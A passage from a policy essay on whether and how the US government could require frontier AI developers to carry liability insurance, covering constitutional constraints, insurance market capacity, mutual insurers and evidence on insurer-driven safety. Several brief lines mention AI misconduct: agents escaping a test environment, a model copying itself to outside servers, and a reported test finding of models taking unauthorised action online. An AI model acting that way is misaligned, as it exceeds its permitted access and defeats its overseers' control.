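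A newer ruling may be more useful to the government. In August 2026 the Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a New Jersey licence before consulting with patients there by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court did not apply strict First Amendment scrutiny, even though a consultation is mostly talking. But the court relied on a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine, and there is no such tradition of regulating frontier AI.

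### Why Congress cannot give state commissioners orders

Congress can't order state insurance departments to check developers' policies. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a law that required states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste or take ownership of it. The Court struck down the ownership provision because Congress may regulate people directly but may not order states to govern on its behalf.

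*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officials. A federal gun law had temporarily required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Two sheriffs challenged the requirement, and the Court sided with them 5–4, even though the task was fairly routine. A duty on state commissioners to certify AI policies would fail for the same reason, even if it involved little work.

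*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) added that Congress can't forbid states to pass laws either. The Court struck down a 1992 statute that barred states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow, and explained that federal law overrides state law by regulating private parties. If Congress wants an AI mandate to ban exclusions, it should therefore write "No insurer may sell a developer a policy that excludes cyberattacks" rather than "No state commissioner may approve a policy that excludes cyberattacks", which would be an order to a state. The first wording would achieve almost the same thing lawfully.

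A provision that unconstitutionally commands the states could invalidate the whole mandate. In *Murphy* the Court also struck down the rest of the betting statute, including provisions aimed at private operators. Under *Bond v. United States* (2011), a private person can challenge a federal law for intruding on the states, so a developer could raise the objection even if every state were willing to help. Congress should include a clause that keeps the rest of the mandate in force if a court strikes down one part.

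The simplest solution is to have a federal agency enforce the mandate. It could receive insurance certificates, approve policy wording, and hear appeals. It could also read the financial reports that insurers already file with the states, which would not require it to give anyone orders. The agency would not need many staff for this because it would supervise only a handful of developers.

Congress could also let each state choose between running its own programme to federal standards and leaving the job to the federal government, as the Surface Mining Act did. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Hodel*, the 1981 coal mining case, because a state that declined did not have to spend money or pass laws. Congress could also pay states that took part, but it could not coerce them as it did in the Affordable Care Act, which threatened existing Medicaid funds worth more than 10% of an average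 state's budget. A modest grant for examining AI insurers would be far smaller.

### Could a president act alone?

A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to act. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute specifically requires AI developers to carry insurance, so the administration would have to find that authority in a more general law.

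The major questions doctrine makes that difficult, because it requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear permission from Congress. In January 2022 the Court blocked a rule that would have made about 84 million workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests, because a workplace safety statute did not clearly authorise it. In February 2026 it held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports during an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

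The administration could reply that an AI insurance rule is small beside the tariffs. If six developers each paid $30 million a year, the total would be $180 million. But the rule would also stop developers from training without cover, which would give the government a great deal of power over an important industry. A court would probably want clear authority for that, and even without the doctrine, the administration would need a statute whose words cover the rule.

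Procurement offers the president a narrower way to require insurance. A 1949 law lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of government purchasing, and federal contracts already commonly require contractors to hold liability insurance. A contract could therefore require a developer to insure against harm from the model the government is buying. It is much less clear that a president could make contractors insure all their frontier work, including models that no agency uses.

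President Joe Biden used this law in September 2021 to order vaccination for employees of federal contractors, which employ about a fifth of the American workforce. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the government at a preliminary stage, reasoning that a law about efficient purchasing did not let the president make health decisions for contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, partly because it held that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the president, but it vacated that decision after Biden withdrew the order. The Supreme Court never resolved the dispute.

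An insurance condition is more closely linked to purchasing than a vaccine requirement is, because a developer bankrupted by a lawsuit can't finish its contract. But the condition wouldn't apply to developers that don't work for the government. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, as CNA notes, so the threat of losing Pentagon contracts would not push the company to buy insurance.

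The Defense Production Act of 1950 is also a poor fit. It lets the president direct scarce materials, collect information about industry, and make companies fill defence orders first. None of these powers seems to extend to making a company buy insurance. The information power may be more useful. Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While the Act is in force, a president could plausibly use this power to ask developers how much insurance they hold, so that Congress would at least know how large the gap in coverage is.

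### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls have already let the government stop a frontier developer from offering its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

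Commerce eased the restriction for some trusted partners on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on two powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence services. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

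The department's legal position had weak points. Mayer Brown explains that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's authority.

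Commerce might be able to use the same powers to require insurance. Export licences often come with conditions, so it might refuse to license a model for foreign users unless the developer held liability cover. Commerce would have some advantages in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

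But the condition would have to serve the purposes of export control, as keeping a hacking tool away from a foreign intelligence service plainly does. Ensuring that an Ohio hospital can collect damages doesn't serve those purposes, and a court might conclude that the department was using a national security law to regulate a domestic market. The condition would also not cover a developer that kept its model inside the company and had no foreign nationals working on it.

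Executive action's main advantage is speed, but it suits an emergency order better than an insurance requirement. The Anthropic restriction lasted 18 days, and a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders on the first day in office. An insurer deciding whether to commit $5 billion of capital to AI policies would want assurance that developers will still have to buy them in five years, which an executive order can't provide. Congress could repeal a statute too, but that would require the votes of both houses and usually the president's signature.

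## How much cover exists, and whether insurers make developers safer

A mandate works only if developers can buy the required insurance, and insurers don't yet sell much of it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story, reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

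### What developers can buy

Other specialist insurers offer similar amounts. Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 1% of the $30 billion policy in the earlier hypothetical.

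Trout's estimate that insurers could cover about $20 billion for one company is consistent with these figures, because it concerns how large a loss the industry could pay, while the limits show how much insurers will risk on frontier AI today. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, forecasts that cover for businesses that use AI agents will reach billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Insurers already have money for AI risks they understand. The broker Aon calls AI data centres the insurance market's "biggest ever opportunity", but these are buildings full of equipment, which insurers know how to price.

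Anthropic similarly warned investors, in the registration statement for its share sale, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, according to the National Law Review. Companies list risks generously in these documents because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But it fits what brokers say, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

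Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. The filings were for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to press reports cited by CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

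The number of filings overstates how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

Most AI cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes silent risks from those insurers expressly cover, those they exclude, and those too large or unusual for private insurance. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. A company with silent cover may not learn whether it is insured until a court decides.

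Policies written for AI have gaps too. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a listed model used for its stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so that exclusion could make a developer's policy nearly worthless. A mandate would have to forbid the exclusion, which would probably make insurers even more reluctant to sell.

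### Many claims from one mistake

Insurers worry less about one large loss than about one mistake that produces thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely have more than 130, so about $130 million will cover its claims in nearly every year. If all the businesses use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available at all times.

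The real market has some of this concentration. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. An insurer that sells a developer a $50 million policy can lose at most $50 million on that policy. But it may also cover hospitals, banks and law firms that use the developer's model, and all of them could claim in the same week.

The report therefore suggests that insurers exclude failures of an outside company's model from these customers' policies for now. That would protect the insurers, but the hospital would have to recover its loss from the developer. CSIS says standard contracts commonly limit what a developer owes a customer to 12 months of fees, with exceptions such as copyright claims. An insurance mandate for developers would help the hospital only if the law also overrode that limit.

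### A requirement that nobody can meet

Allen argues that most businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the insurance that ports required. An AI insurance mandate could unintentionally prohibit frontier training in the same way. If Congress required $10 billion of cover from an outside insurer, and nobody sold more than $300 million, every frontier developer would have to stop training.

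A lack of willing insurers would probably make little difference under the commerce clause. The case for a conditional mandate already assumes that Congress could forbid uninsured training, and Congress could rationally decide that nobody should train a frontier model until insurers are willing to cover it. A developer's objection to a compelled purchase would, if anything, be weaker, since there would be no insurance to buy.

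A shortage of cover would also strengthen other legal arguments. If Congress told an agency to require as much cover as insurers will sell on reasonable terms, the agency could not demand $10 billion if no insurer offered that much. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out a quota for a plant-based fuel because the Environmental Protection Agency had tilted its supply forecast upwards to encourage producers. A developer that publishes model weights could cite the Skokie case, in which courts would not enforce an insurance requirement that marchers couldn't meet. If all insurers withdrew at once, the developer could argue that private companies had imposed a ban that no public official had chosen.

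The policy case changes much more. Supporters want insurers to charge careful developers less than careless ones, but a requirement nobody can meet would stop careful and careless developers alike. If the law accepted a developer's own assets in place of insurance, the richest companies could continue and the start-ups would have to stop, however careful they were. If the aim is to pause frontier training, which some people would welcome, Congress should debate a pause and the conditions for ending it, instead of letting insurers decide when it ends.

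### Filling the gap

Self-insurance is the quickest way to avoid an accidental ban. A developer might set up a captive, an insurer it owns that covers only its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. Allen calls a captive a "balance sheet partition" because it moves the developer's money without adding anyone else's. Victims would still gain something if the law prevented the developer from taking the money back. But no outsider would lose money if the developer was careless, so Trout would not let a pure captive satisfy a mandate. Excluding pure captives makes sense for safety but carries more legal risk, since the federal insurance laws for trucks, ships and mines all accept some form of self-insurance.

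Congress could also phase in the required amount, perhaps starting at $300 million and moving towards $5 billion as the market grew, with an agency checking each year how much cover insurers would sell. With a low limit, however, premiums would barely reflect catastrophic risk. For the developer in the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster, a fair premium for $300 million of cover against it would be $300,000. Halving the risk would save $150,000 in premiums, which would hardly help to pay for a $15 million safety measure. Smaller accidents are more likely and would add to the premium, but in the early years an insurer would still have more influence by refusing to cover a developer with poor safeguards than by charging it more.

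A federal backstop would cover losses above the private limit. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. Allen prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays before the government does, to the terrorism programme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy that may have made policyholders less careful. In return for federal cover, the government could demand security measures and charge developers a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. Private evaluators can't produce these scores.

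The statute would need to clearly define the event that triggers federal payment. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An AI disaster could produce a similar dispute over whether the model, its user or a hacker caused the damage, while victims waited for their money.

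The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes are unlikely to fill much of the gap soon. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts such bonds' share of the cyber insurance market at about 0.5%. Investors must set aside the whole sum in advance, which makes the cover expensive, and someone still has to assess the developer's risk.

### A mutual insurer for developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Rajiv Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Because the developers would have their own money at stake, the authors expect the mutual to enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research.

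The authors think ordinary lawsuits are too slow and that the industry learns too little from them, since most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. If one member's agents escaped a test environment, engineers from the other members could study the logs, find the flaw and make the repair a condition of everyone's cover. A confidential settlement might leave the same flaw in five other laboratories.

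Rivals can insure each other through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do, according to Oxford Law Blogs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, with helping nuclear operators regulate themselves. But that mutual mainly insures operators' own plants, which they already have a strong reason to protect, and the income they lose during shutdowns. A separate insurance pool covers the public's claims. An AI mutual would cover harm to others, and its members might find it cheaper to fight third parties' claims or agree on standards that suit all the members. Outside reinsurers and independent directors could reduce that problem.

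A single flaw shared by its members could also bankrupt the mutual, as it could any small pool of similar developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the mutual would need traditional insurers' expertise but could not expect them to supply most of the money.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist all work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and which Dattani and Kvist helped found (Fortune, 2025). They write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AIUC also develops the standards, audits and risk models that other insurers would need. They could therefore profit from a mandate whether or not AIUC itself insured the developers. Trout says in his 2025 paper that AIUC did not fund the work, and in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research behind that article before joining the company. Their financial interest is a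 good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell insurance, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### When insurance reduces harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout asks when insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones. Moral hazard makes insured companies less careful, but insurers can counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

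*R* can be large only if companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout thinks frontier developers probably take too little, for reasons beyond an inability to pay damages. They race for market share, underestimate the risks, and may expect the government to rescue them. Safety research also benefits rivals that didn't pay for it. Suppose a $50 million project would save each of six developers $20 million in expected losses. No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all six would save $120 million.

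Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt strangers. If a coding model keeps breaking customers' software, the customers can switch to a competitor, so the developer already has a commercial reason to fix the model. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits crimes, the victims may never have been customers, so they can't punish the developer by switching.

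Whether insurers make developers more careful depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the competition between insurers. Trout concludes that the best arrangement is a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that such an insurer would form without a carefully designed mandate. He also sees an advantage in strict liability, because companies gain less from legal manoeuvres and insurers can concentrate on the technology.

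A single insurer wouldn't have to underprice risk to compete for customers, and it could keep the savings from its own research. But a developer it rejected couldn't buy insurance elsewhere, so the design Trout prefers for safety is also the one most open to a delegation challenge.

### What the historical cases show

Trout's appendix examines how insurers priced four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. These are better comparisons for AI than house fires, but they don't clearly show that insurers made anyone safer. Federal inspectors supervised nuclear plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the plants' safety record. Insurers badly underpriced terrorism risk before September 2001 and then stopped covering it.

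Road safety is a more encouraging case. Trout and his AIUC colleagues note that car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Its crash ratings and campaign for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute probably saved many lives, but it can't have caused the whole fall because the century was more than half over when it began. Car insurers also receive a constant supply of claims, so they learn quickly whether a safety feature works.

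The best evidence for a mandate comes from oil and gas. Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who examined a Texas rule that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved after the rule, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. This supports making companies prove they can pay, but it is weaker evidence that insurers teach companies to be careful, because some of the improvement came from risky producers shrinking or leaving.

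### The case against regulation by insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the best-known academic case against relying on insurers in their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have failed to prevent moral hazard or cooperate with each other, and have cut prices to win customers. Some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout also cites the article for the view that insurance sometimes reduces harm, so the disagreement is partly one of degree.

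Cyber insurance is the sceptics' strongest example. CSIS summarises Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Allen accepts this history but blames a lack of shared data and independent checks, and he thinks governments could supply both for AI. That is plausible, though cyber insurers mostly didn't build these themselves despite having two decades and plenty of money to do so.

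The concern about hidden information already applies to AI. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny cover to a developer's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This might make directors take such reports seriously, but it might also make them prefer that staff not write them.

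A deeper problem is that when disasters are rare, an insurer can learn little about the risk from its own claims record. Suppose an insurer covers six developers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a disaster every year. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.999¹²⁰, or about 89%. If every developer halved its risk, the chance would be about 94%. After 20 years without a disaster, the insurer would have almost no evidence about which group it had been covering, and an executive who had charged half the proper premium would probably still look successful.

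Insurers can partly address this by pricing near misses and test results instead of waiting for disasters. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That is enough for an insurer to see whether new safeguards reduce the rate, but it still has to guess how often such actions would cause serious damage. Insurers also can't always test the most dangerous models. According to an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, restricted access leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

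Abraham is more optimistic about whether AI is insurable. In May 2026 he and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears that it is not would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market will grow. This is consistent with his earlier scepticism, because an insurer can profitably cover accidents without preventing many of them.

### Collecting information first

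Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI scenarios, as the Treasury does each year for terrorism insurance. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate what they and the government would pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those the Treasury asks respond. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

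An AI scenario might describe an agent that disables payment systems at 500 hospitals. Insurers would have to check which of their policies would pay, and this would expose the silent cover that many don't know they provide. Carpenter and colleagues also expect that putting a price on each scenario would calm some exaggerated fears. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread much further than a terrorist attack, but argue that many of the losses, such as those from a cyberattack or a bioweapon, would resemble ones that insurers already study.

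The exercise would be well worth doing, but it would give insurers only part of what they need to set a fair premium. A fair premium depends on both the probability and the size of a disaster, and the scenarios mainly help estimate size. The scenarios should also require estimates of total damage, not only insured damage, because an insurer that had excluded AI from every policy could otherwise report a loss of zero.

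Allen's recommendations would help insurers estimate the probability of losses. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an incident database with voluntary, anonymous reports of ordinary failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. Pilots already report near misses under a similar arrangement because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. He also wants state insurance commissioners to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed such a deadline for cyber risks in 2019.

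Besides the staged federal backstop, Allen recommends licensed private verifiers. Weil criticises this system because developers choose and pay their own examiners. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and could ban them from owning shares in the companies they check. That ban wouldn't stop a verifier from being lenient to keep a client, but an insurer that relied on the verifier's work would have its own money at risk and could refuse reports from a lenient one. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this verification model, paid for Allen's report and has an interest in its conclusions.

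None of Allen's four recommendations requires developers to buy insurance. He would first make the risk easier to insure, and he thinks a private market would then grow. This avoids accidentally banning developers who can't get cover, but better information gives judgment-proof developers, who couldn't pay large damages anyway, little reason to buy it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

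The most useful evidence would come from how insurers and developers behave before a disaster, because neither side can learn much by waiting for one. Research could start with ordinary businesses that insure their AI agents, since there could soon be thousands of them and their smaller accidents happen often enough to count. An insurer could choose at random which customers receive an inspection or a discount for fixing a known weakness, then compare their incidents over the next year with those of customers who weren't chosen. Simply comparing insured businesses with uninsured ones would be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

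If the inspected customers had no fewer incidents, Trout's case would be seriously weakened, because insurers would have failed under much easier conditions than those in frontier AI. Finding fewer incidents would help his case less, because insurers' success with small, frequent accidents is weak evidence of how well they judge catastrophes.

Officials could give ten insurers the same confidential test results from two frontier AI laboratories, one with clearly better containment, and ask each insurer to quote for the same policy. If nearly all of them charged the safer laboratory substantially less, premiums would give developers a reason to improve. If quotes for the same laboratory ranged from $5 million to $500 million, with no consistent discount for the safer one, a developer's premium would depend mostly on which insurer it asked. Congress could collect these quotes while the required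 cover was still low, and raise the amount only if insurers could tell the two laboratories apart.
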